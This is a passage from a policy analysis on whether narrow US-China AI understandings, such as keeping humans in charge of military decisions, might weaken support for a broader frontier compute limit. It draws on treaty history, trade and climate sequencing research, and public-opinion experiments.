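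Several of these countries backed a weaker rule in the older forum. The draft protocol its members considered in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have allowed newer ones that had a safeguard, such as a mechanism to destroy bomblets that failed to explode. For newer weapons without a safeguard, members could have delayed compliance for up to 12 years.

Supporters of the protocol argued that the 2008 ban did not cover most of the world's cluster munitions. By the American estimate, countries outside the ban held 85–90% of them. The United States said the protocol would immediately prohibit more than two million of its own cluster munitions, over a third of its stockpile.

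About 50 countries refused, which blocked the draft because the forum required consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross had warned that governments would, for the first time, be adopting a weaker humanitarian rule than one they already had. Opponents also pointed out that weapons made before 1980 were over thirty years old and near the end of their useful lives, so their owners would soon have scrapped many of them anyway.

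No protocol followed, and no treaty aimed at cluster munitions bound the countries outside the ban. The United States had planned to stop using its least reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018, but abandoned the deadline in 2017. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the ban in March 2025.

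The protocol would probably not have prevented much of this. If it had taken effect in 2013, its members could have postponed the rules for their newer weapons until 2025. A binding text might have made it harder for the United States to drop its own deadline, but that would have been a modest gain.

### Early and late deals

When a weak agreement comes first, the stronger one it might displace does not exist yet. There was no full test ban in 1963, so the partial ban's harm, if any, was to make a full ban less likely later. In 2011 the stronger treaty on cluster munitions already had a text and more than 100 signatories, and its supporters were trying to recruit others. A government thinking of joining it could have signed the weaker protocol instead and still told its voters that it had acted. A government criticized for using cluster munitions could have replied that a UN-backed treaty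 allowed them.

A weaker deal that comes after a full ban is also easier to fight. Its opponents can compare the two texts clause by clause, and in 2011 they took part in the negotiations and could veto the deal. Countries that have already accepted the ban remain bound by it. The main danger is that a weaker deal could discourage other countries from joining the ban and reduce the stigma that the ban attaches to the weapon.

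Those losses have to be weighed against the weaker deal's benefits among countries that will never accept the stronger one. If countries outside the ban held 87 of every 100 cluster munitions and gave up a third of them, 29 would go, more than twice the 13 that everyone else held, which makes the protocol look attractive. The opponents' case depends on the claims that most of the 29 were due to be scrapped anyway and that the full ban discourages even non-members from using the weapon. The war in Ukraine has weakened the second claim, but the first still makes their refusal look reasonable.

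CORSIA falls between the two kinds because the stronger European law already existed but was mostly suspended, so its defenders had less to protect. A narrow AI treaty signed now would be an early deal, since no group of states has yet adopted a frontier limit for it to undercut. If some states adopted a cap on training compute, and those that refused were later offered a looser one, the same problem would arise as in 2011.

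## What do theory and studies of many agreements predict?

Studying a single treaty can't show what would have happened without it. Theorists address this by modelling how governments with different aims would bargain, while economists compare large numbers of similar measures, mainly tariffs. Much of the theory is about how agreements gain members, but a narrow AI agreement would have to expand to cover new subjects, so only part of that theory applies to it.

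### Starting with the keenest states

Governments designing a treaty often have to choose between many members and strict rules, because a rule that everyone will accept has to suit the least willing state. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) proposes easing this trade-off by having the states that want the most cooperation start alone and then admit the others, starting with the most enthusiastic.

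Suppose five states each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and a treaty would require every member to make the same percentage cut. State A wants a 50% cut, B 40%, C 30%, D 20% and E 10%. The members start from zero and change the cut one percentage point at a time. Every change, up or down, needs two-thirds of the votes.

If all five join at the start, a change needs four votes. A, B, C and D vote for increases until the cut reaches 20%, when D stops supporting them. The treaty then removes 100 tonnes. If A, B and C start alone, a change needs only two votes, so A and B can raise the cut to 40%. The three states then remove 120 tonnes.

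Now the three founders admit D. Both C and D would like a weaker rule, but they need three of the four votes. When E joins, three members want a weaker rule, but they need four of the five votes. The cut stays at 40%, so the five states remove 200 tonnes, twice as much as if they had all joined at the start.

| Founding members | Final cut, two-thirds rule | Final cut, simple majority |
|---|---|---|
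| All five | 20% | 30% |
| A, B and C, then D, then E | 40% | 30% |
| C, D and E, then B, then A | 20% | 30% |

The order of entry matters only because of the two-thirds rule. Under a simple majority, the treaty ends at C's preferred 30% whoever starts it. The two-thirds rule makes a weak start as hard to change as a strong one. If C, D and E found the treaty, they settle on 20%. Three of the five members eventually want a stricter rule, but they are one vote short, so the treaty stays at the 20% it started with.

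The example does not explain why D and E would join. E wants a 10% cut but would do better outside, where it could enjoy cleaner air without cutting at all. It would join only if membership brought another benefit, such as access to a market. The European Union offers market access, and the Montreal Protocol's trade bans had a similar effect.

Downs and colleagues drew on the history of the EU and of twenty environmental agreements to argue that large agreements tend to become more demanding if they start with few members. The EU fits the pattern well, since it began with six members and later took on projects as demanding as a single currency. The environmental agreements are weaker evidence, because there are only twenty of them and founders choose how many states to invite. Founders with an ambitious aim might invite few states and also adopt strict rules later, even if starting small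 made no difference.

A similar trade-off could appear as an agreement gains members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* looks for one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), where members usually decide by consensus. Its models of trade between pairs of countries suggest that both had their largest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. But many developing countries that joined GATT later had to make few commitments, so the average effect could have fallen even if the original members kept all of theirs.

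### When members can follow different rules

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member has to adopt the same policy. For example, two states might want a clean lake while a third cares much less. If the treaty can set a separate limit for each state, the first two have no reason to pollute more when the third joins. The third state only wants permission for its own pollution, and the treaty can give it a looser limit that is still better than none.

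Gilligan worked through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each choose a pollution level of 1 and the fifth would choose 2. Each state wants the others to pollute nothing. State 1 proposes the treaty.

| Pollution level | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
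| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

When state 5, the most reluctant state, joins, three of the others cut their pollution more. They gain so much from state 5's reduction that state 1 can ask them for larger cuts and they will still sign. State 1 keeps a little of the gain for itself by polluting slightly more.

The weak point is that state 5 would be better off outside the treaty while the other four cut. Gilligan's model rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect if any invited state refuses, and that bargaining then continues. He acknowledges that real treaties do not usually need every relevant state to ratify. His historical examples still count against the advice to start small. GATT began with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies, and admitted India in 1948 although India was among the most protectionist countries. Arguments about who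 was ready to join did arise with Europe's single currency, where all members had to share one monetary policy.

A cap on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would set the same threshold for everyone, so the trade-off would apply. Separate national limits would avoid the trade-off in principle, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a lower limit than the other. Starting with the most willing states would not help much either unless they included those two.

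Downs and colleagues and Gilligan both hold a treaty's subject fixed and ask who joins, so neither theory covers the addition of new subjects, which is the growth a narrow AI agreement would need most. When the keen states want to add a subject, the voting rule in the first example works against them. Suppose the five states have settled on a 40% cut in carbon dioxide, and A, B and C want to add methane. They need four votes, so D and E can stop them. The same voting rule that lets a minority stop an existing limit from being weakened also lets it block limits on anything new. An understanding between two presidents has the strictest version of this rule, since either can refuse any addition.

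### Small wins and what they build

Work on climate policy deals more directly with how agreements grow in scope and depth. In *A model of dynamic climate governance*, Urpelainen (2013) thinks politics does not yet allow a full solution to global warming, so he recommends a series of feasible "small wins" guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive regime. In his view, a small win should mainly build the technology and political support that a larger agreement will need. The big dream also helps governments that act separately, and years apart, choose steps that fit together. Bessent described no such aim for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

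Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describe in more detail how one measure could prepare for another. They group the obstacles to strict climate policy into four kinds: cost, opposition from those who would pay, weak institutions, and the temptation to let other countries do the work. Policy can be only as strict as the tightest obstacle allows. Suppose cost limits a country to a 20% cut in emissions, and political opposition would limit it to 30%. If a subsidy makes clean technology cheap enough for a 50% cut, the achievable cut rises only to 30%, and the next measure has to deal with the opposition.

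Germany is their main example of an early measure lowering later costs. In 2000, a law guaranteed producers of renewable power a fixed price for many years. Solar power then needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. The guaranteed market let manufacturers and installers learn by doing, and costs eventually came close to those of fossil fuels, though the world market drove much of the later fall. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and then set a target of at least 80% for 2050.

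An early measure can also create supporters. Subsidies give a few companies a large benefit, which gives them a strong reason to organise. In California, renewable energy firms, investors and some utilities helped defeat a 2010 ballot proposal that would have effectively repealed the state's climate rules. The political scientist Jonas Meckling and his colleagues described the strategy of building support through subsidies as "Carrots buy sticks", in a paper covered by E&E News. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) similarly advises that the first climate policies should focus on building new interest groups and winning over existing ones.

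But the people who gain from the first step may oppose the second. Pahle and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies became significant opponents of a stricter carbon price, because it would have replaced the subsidies they relied on. Gas-fired power stations in North America reduced emissions by displacing coal, but their owners may now resist deeper cuts. Rules that apply only to new factories create similar opposition, because owners of old factories get an exemption that governments find hard to remove.

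Costs can turn the public against a measure too. The surcharge that paid for Germany's subsidies rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013, and the government responded to criticism by replacing fixed prices with auctions. It also reduced or waived the surcharge for heavy industry. By 2016 this applied to more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity. Pahle and colleagues think the policy survived because of these exemptions.

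Pahle and colleagues call growth in strictness "ratcheting up" and growth in coverage "ratcheting out". California is an example of ratcheting out. In 2002 the state passed a law on greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2006 it passed one covering the whole economy, which led to a cap on total emissions. Of the cases in this literature, this comes closest to a rule on one use growing into a general limit. However, a single legislature passed both laws without needing any other government to agree, and an agency with decades of experience in air pollution carried them out. Pahle and colleagues also trace the choice of a market covering many sectors to a recommendation by a state advisory team, so it is unclear how much the car law contributed.

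They require anyone making such a claim to show that an obstacle existed, that the earlier policy helped remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Most of the evidence doesn't show all three. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards a carbon price. But governments would adopt the easy policies first even if those did nothing to help the hard ones pass.

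*Starting low, reaching high*, by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, looked more closely at how this worked in two EU policies, the carbon market and the renewable energy law. They found that early versions of a policy affected later ones. Some design choices seemed to help, including tools to control costs, compensation for reluctant parties, and the option of moving decisions from national governments to the EU.

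A newer study gives less reason to expect that an easy first step will make later steps smaller. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the US economy to compare policies that begin with subsidies with policies that begin with penalties. When both reached the same long-term emissions, the subsidy-first path still needed penalties of similar size later. According to Scimex's *'Carrots' can't save the climate*, a carbon price that started in 2035 or 2045 had to be at least as high as one used without subsidies. The model does not show whether subsidies would make voters more willing to accept that price. If AI is similar, a narrow agreement might make a frontier limit easier to pass, but the limit would have to be just as strict.

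### Building blocks and stumbling blocks in trade

Researchers have much more to compare in trade, because each country sets thousands of separate tariffs and a trade deal affects some of them more than others. WTO members normally have to charge all other members the same tariff on a product, called the most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariff. Preferential trade agreements are an exception that lets a few countries charge one another less. Researchers ask whether these smaller deals lead the countries in them to lower their MFN tariffs, which would open trade with everyone, or to keep them high.

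In the late 1980s and early 1990s, worldwide trade talks had stalled and the United States and Europe were pursuing preferential deals. Economists began to debate whether such deals were a "building block" or a "stumbling block" for general liberalisation (Karacaovali and Limão, 2008).

Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, used detailed data on US tariffs to provide the first systematic evidence that preferential trade deals can hinder wider tariff cuts. In the Uruguay Round, the worldwide talks that ended in 1994, the United States cut its general tariffs less on products it imported under preferential deals than on similar products it did not. Comparing products within one country removes influences that affect all of them, such as a president's attitude to trade. Limão reports in *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade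 Liberalization* that the EU's agreements had the same effect in those talks.

Limão's explanation is that the United States and the EU used their tariff preferences to get something in return. His paper *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* models deals in which a large economy offers lower tariffs in exchange for cooperation on matters such as labour standards or intellectual property. If the general tariff on shirts is 10% and a partner pays nothing, the partner has an advantage of ten percentage points over its competitors and will do a lot to keep it. If the large economy cuts the general tariff to 4%, the advantage falls to four points, and the threat of withdrawing it becomes weaker. The large economy therefore has a reason to keep the general tariff high.

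*Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) found the opposite in Latin America. It compared tariffs by industry in ten countries from 1990 to 2001. When a country lowered an industry's tariff for its trade partners, it tended to lower its general tariff in that industry too. It cut the general tariff more when the partner was an important supplier.

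The likely reason is that a preferential deal can lead a country to buy from a seller whose price before tariffs is higher. Suppose a country charges a 10% tariff on a machine that an outsider sells for $100 and a partner sells for $105. Before the deal, the tariff applies to both, so buyers choose the outsider's machine at $110 and the government collects $10. The deal exempts the partner's machine from the tariff, so buyers switch to it at $105. They save $5, but the government loses $10. If the government then cuts the general tariff to 4%, the outsider's machine costs $104, buyers switch back, and the government collects $4, recovering part of the revenue it lost through the deal.

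Customs unions were the exception in Latin America. Members of a customs union share one external tariff, so a member that would gain from lowering it cannot act alone. Together they also have more power to push down the prices outsiders charge, which gives them a reason to keep tariffs up. Argentina and Brazil, the largest members of the Mercosur customs union, applied roughly the same general tariffs in 2014 as in 1995, according to Bown and Tovar (2016). In the early 1990s, both also began using antidumping duties and safeguards more regularly. These temporary barriers can replace some of the protection lost when tariffs fall. *Preferential and multilateral liberalization* (2019) counted these barriers and still found a building-block effect overall in Latin America.

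### Why the trade studies disagree

One possible explanation is that tariffs in Latin America started higher, so buying from the wrong seller cost more there. Another is that the United States and the EU are large enough to influence world prices. Kuenzel and Sharma (2021), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, tested both ideas on a worldwide set of tariffs for 2000–2011. They first derived the tariff that would serve a country best if its partners paid none:

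best tariff rate = (1 ÷ σ) × [1 − (imports from partners ÷ imports from outsiders) × k ÷ (1 − k)]

Here σ measures how strongly foreign supply responds to price, and k is the share of a tariff increase that reaches domestic prices. If σ is 5 and k is 0.5, the best tariff for a country that imports nothing from partners is 20%. If partners supply a quarter as much as outsiders, the best tariff falls to 15%.

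To test this, Kuenzel and Sharma had to account for an industry's lobbyists, who can influence both preferential and general tariffs. They predicted how much of each product a country would import from its partners using the partners' sales to the rest of the world, which the importing country's lobbyists can hardly affect. A rise of ten percentage points in the partners' share of imports lowered the general tariff by about 0.4 points. The average share rose by about ten points over the whole period, so the effect was small, roughly the difference between a tariff of 10% and one of 9.6%.

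The building-block effect was about the same for countries with high and low tariffs and for large and small importers, which counts against both explanations. It came mostly from deeper agreements, which covered many policies besides tariffs, and again it did not appear in customs unions. Kuenzel and Sharma argue that depth matters because a deeper deal discriminates more against outsiders, which costs members more and so gives them more to recover. Their study measured the share of imports, while Limão measured the effect of the preferences themselves, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

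Limão's account of the preferences' purpose seems the best remaining explanation for the American result, and the customs-union effect may explain part of the European one. The Latin American study also tracked a different kind of tariff cut, one that governments could make on their own when it suited them. Limão studied cuts that the United States was negotiating with the rest of the world, where a country can trade a cut for concessions. A frontier limit is more like the negotiated cuts, because each side would want the other's commitment before giving its own. The encouraging results from Latin America are therefore weaker evidence about AI than their number suggests.

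### What makes a first agreement grow

In the trade and climate studies, an agreement is more likely to grow when it leaves its members with a burden that a wider one would ease, and less likely when members hold an advantage that a wider one would take away. Suppose several countries agreed on safety tests for AI and gave one another easier access to advanced chips. That access might persuade other countries to join, but it would be worth less with each new member, and existing members could come to prefer a small group. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches places almost no burden on its parties and gives them no privilege, so these theories predict that it would create little pressure for or against a wider agreement.

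Agreements that let a majority or a single member go further have a better record than those that need everyone's consent, as the results for customs unions suggest. Making an agreement hard to change is useful mainly when its starting rule is already strict.

Even a first agreement that burdens its members may not grow, because they can also escape the burden by abandoning the agreement. If some countries capped training compute and others did not, companies under the cap would lose ground to foreign rivals. They could lobby their governments to bring those rivals in or to drop the cap, and dropping it would usually be quicker. When fuel prices rose, Ryanair made a similar switch over the EU carbon market, from lobbying to extend it to lobbying for relief from it.

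## Does taking a small step reduce support for a larger one?

Most experiments on whether a small measure reduces support for a larger one concern climate policy. Several found that it did, by 8 to 19 percentage points in the best-documented series. Others found no effect or an increase in support, and the result depends a lot on how much people think the small measure achieves.

### A green default and a carbon tax

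A nudge steers people towards one choice without forbidding the others. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularise nudges, wrote that people who feared nudges would displace stronger policies had only a newspaper opinion piece to cite. George Loewenstein, who had co-written that piece, then tested the idea in six experiments with Hagmann and Ho. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (2019), they report that a green energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax across the experiments.

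Participants imagined they were policymakers. The nudge was a default that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, one group could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other group could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, with or without the default.

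| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax when it came alone or first | Support when the default was also on offer or came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same wording | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax, green default | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, pension default | 400 | 44% | 44% |
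| Order of the two decisions, general sample | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order of the two decisions, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment, no explanation | 379 | 70% | 60% |
| Last experiment, default described as minor | 390 | 70% | 72% |

Chance could explain the drops from 72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 70% to 60%, but all three are in the same direction. The pension row rules out a simple reluctance to adopt two policies at once, because a default that enrolled workers in a pension did not change support for the carbon tax. The pension default did reduce support for a larger policy that also concerned retirement, from 59% to 41%.

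The effect ran in only one direction, as people who decided on the tax first were just as willing to adopt the default afterwards. Asking for the larger measure first therefore has no downside in a survey, but in a negotiation between governments, a rival might walk out.

Participants in the first experiment rated the default about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The policy-school graduates, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, rated the default slightly higher. In the last experiment, Hagmann and colleagues told one group that the default would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the tax was 72% in that group, compared with 60% among people who saw the default without this explanation, and the default stayed about as popular. The true gain could be from about 1 to 21 points, so the explanation probably helps, but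 it may not remove the default's whole effect on support for the tax. Pointing out that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well.

Mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because even people who knew the tax was more effective became less likely to adopt it when the default was available. Hagmann and colleagues suggest that people want to solve the problem without paying much, and hope that a cheap measure will let them.

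These surveys took about five minutes and asked about imaginary decisions, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. In an experiment with 2,688 Americans, Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, found that videos about climate norms and carbon taxes raised support at first, but the increase had faded several months later. A drop in support might fade in the same way, unless politicians keep bringing up the small measure.

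### Reminders of what people have already done

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, tested whether thinking about their own efforts made people less willing to support government action. He surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan roughly four years after the campaign. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

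Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that people who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Opposition to government action increased most among those who ticked the most boxes. A list with a single, very easy step had no effect.

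Only one group in the experiment filled in a checklist, but both had lived through the same campaign. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a reminder and doesn't show that saving electricity in 2011 itself reduced anyone's support for a larger step. The same distinction between taking a step and being reminded of it applies to a narrow AI agreement. Voters may barely notice the signing, but a government that wants credit for the agreement will keep reminding them of it.

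Researchers in New Zealand found a similar effect in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this lowered their support for climate policy in farming and had a smaller effect on their support for biodiversity policy.

*Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only in some cases where the policy seemed to put the costs on individuals rather than industry. Studies of spillover, the effect of one behaviour on another, are also mixed. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that the average spillover between green behaviours was close to zero for actions and slightly positive for stated intentions.

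One explanation for the mixed results is that people who take a first step may conclude either that they have done their share or that they are the kind of person who cares. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews the evidence and advises campaigners to present each action as a step towards the higher goal. Urpelainen's advice to pair small wins with a big dream follows the same logic, though he was writing about governments.

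### Companies that act before the law does

Experiments on voluntary action by companies are closer to the AI case than experiments on household energy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted their own environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so one company's pledge would probably reduce support for regulation less than an industry-wide pledge.

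The result for activists may matter most. Losing a few points of public support might not change a legislature's vote, but the legislature may never vote at all if the campaign's organisers quit. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, found the same kind of effect in Switzerland on support for rules about how companies behave in other countries.

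Companies can also forestall a law without misleading anyone. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled firms that regulate themselves just enough to make lobbying for a law not worth its cost. Suppose a law would cut a pollutant by 60 tonnes, each tonne removed is worth $1 million to the public, and campaigners would have to spend $25 million to get the law passed. The campaign would bring a net gain of $35 million. If the firms voluntarily cut 36 tonnes before it starts, the law would remove only another 24 tonnes, worth $24 million, so the campaigners would not go ahead. The firms would avoid the last 24 tonnes of cuts and the cost of fighting the law.

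In this example, the public does slightly better without the law, gaining $36 million instead of $35 million. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) cites the model to support the point that crowding out can benefit society when self-regulation saves the cost of making and fighting over rules.

The result changes if the campaigners count only the benefit to their own members. If the members receive half of the total, the law is worth $30 million to them, which is still more than the $25 million cost of the campaign. But the firms now have to cut only 11 tonnes to prevent the campaign, because the other 49 are worth $24.5 million to the members, just under what it would cost. The public as a whole ends up with $11 million instead of $35 million. This version is more realistic for AI, because a frontier limit would affect far more people than belong to any group campaigning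 for it.

The public also loses if firms drop their voluntary cuts once the campaign has broken up, or if the cuts persuade legislators to write a weaker law. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model regulators, firms and boycotts over time and find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A few years' delay may be acceptable if it makes reducing pollution cheaper, but it may be a serious drawback for AI.

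*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) describes a case in which a weak measure does no harm to a stronger one. Governments may offer companies voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a tax impossible, in which case the agreements are not the reason there is no tax.

### Surveys and experiments about AI

The experiments on AI test related questions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that presented AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad. The positive message lowered support for regulation. This suggests that reassurance about one effect of AI can weaken demand for rules, but the experiment didn't test the effect of telling people that a government or company had already acted on the risks.

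Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from present problems. Among 10,800 participants, the warnings did not have this effect, and people still gave priority to harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This is evidence against the idea that concern about one AI risk has to displace concern about another. But news of a narrow deal differs from a warning, because people would hear that somebody has dealt with a risk.

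In most of the analyses in the US survey *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the AI industry more were less supportive of both mild and strong regulation. A pledge that made companies look trustworthy might therefore reduce support for both, though the survey can't show that trust was the cause. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that the public doubts the industry's own proposals, which may limit how much a pledge reassures people. Most people in that poll evidently supported both mild and stronger rules: 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky system.

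A narrow agreement might make voters less keen on limiting frontier AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which a majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to a ban or to leaving companies alone. A narrow agreement is probably most likely to satisfy people who want something in between.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest of these experiments, conducted in December 2025. They asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals with randomly varied features. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules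 to national ones by about three points, and more strongly for military AI. But Chinese participants preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. A frontier limit most needs these two countries, and there may be little public demand in either for an international agreement that a narrow deal could reduce.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply with a survey. They could tell one group about the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, tell a second group nothing, and ask both whether they support a cap on training compute. If 60% of the second group supported the cap, about 1,500 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a five-point drop in the first. Researchers could also tell a third group about the understanding and explain that it places no limit on what either country builds. A second survey a few months later would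 show whether any effect had lasted.

### From voters to governments

A survey participant can choose a carbon tax alone, but a government needs other governments to agree to an international limit. If American officials reject a compute cap because they expect China to cheat, they will reject it whether or not the two countries have agreed on something smaller. A 15-point drop in support in a survey is therefore weak evidence of how much the chance of a treaty would fall.

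Negotiators should also be harder to mislead about what a small agreement does, since they spend months on its wording. The policy-school graduates give some reason for caution, because they overrated the default despite their training. But they spent only minutes on it and had no staff to correct them.

The findings apply better to the public pressure that leads governments to negotiate. A government that already wants a frontier limit for its own security may barely notice a drop in public support. One that is negotiating only because voters are alarmed might stop once the alarm fades, much as the campaign for a full test ban weakened after 1963. The starting level of support matters too. A drop of 19 points, the largest in the carbon tax experiments, would leave a comfortable majority of 61% if support started at 80%, but only 36% if it started at 55%.

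It is harder to say whether small steps would reduce support for a frontier limit. Its direct costs would fall mainly on a few AI companies, and *Moderating spillover* suggests that policies of this kind are fairly unlikely to lose support this way. But Malhotra and colleagues also studied rules for companies, and found that modest voluntary programmes weakened support for them. Their finding deserves more weight here because they tested activists and officials as well as voters, and their small step came from the organisations that the larger rule would have restricted. A narrow AI deal could plausibly weaken public demand for a frontier limit temporarily. The experiments give much less reason to think it would stop governments that had their own reasons to want one.

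In the carbon tax experiment, it helped when the researchers explained how little the small measure achieved. But governments that have just signed a deal have good reason to make it sound important, so campaigners and journalists would have to explain what it leaves out each time a minister brings it up.

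## Which narrow AI agreements exist between states, and have they grown?

The United States and China have discussed AI at four summits since November 2024. They have signed no AI treaty, and neither has accepted a limit on what AI it may build. But the talks have expanded from nuclear weapons to military action in general, and the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

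| Summit | What they agreed on AI | Form | Verification | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements by both governments | None | AI that advises commanders, all other weapons, all development |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To communicate better about AI risks | Nothing signed on AI | None | Everything |
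| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate lists of results | None announced | Everything |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | An American official's account | None announced | AI that advises commanders, all development |

### From nuclear weapons to "major military actions"

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement, so no legislature had to approve it and either country could drop it without notice. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because American policy already required a human in the loop.

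In Shenzhen two years later, Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to other kinds of military action. The main source is Scott Bessent, who, according to AsiaOne, described the commitment in three different ways in one television interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

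An armed drone that selected and destroyed a single truck on its own would violate the first version. A government could argue that the strike complied with the other two, because destroying one truck is not a major operation.

Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than having control. An officer who approves an AI system's list of 500 targets in ten minutes spends just over a second on each, and is arguably still involved in the attack. The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the Lima statement but may require less human control.

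The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Official accounts leave a lot out, so the omission doesn't show that Xi refused the commitment. But in 2024 both governments published the same promise, whereas China could now deny having promised anything specific. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

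BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader result, but doesn't say what the guardrails are. Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without defining it. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) says the three-way talks produced no new agreement on advanced technology. The "guardrails" may be another name for the promise about military decisions.

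On the same day, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration on peace. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), affirms that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. It could have brought Russia into the Lima commitment, but it does not mention AI or human control of launch decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the declaration set no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin said it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

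### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The most concrete results came from the Washington summit in September. According to China's list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

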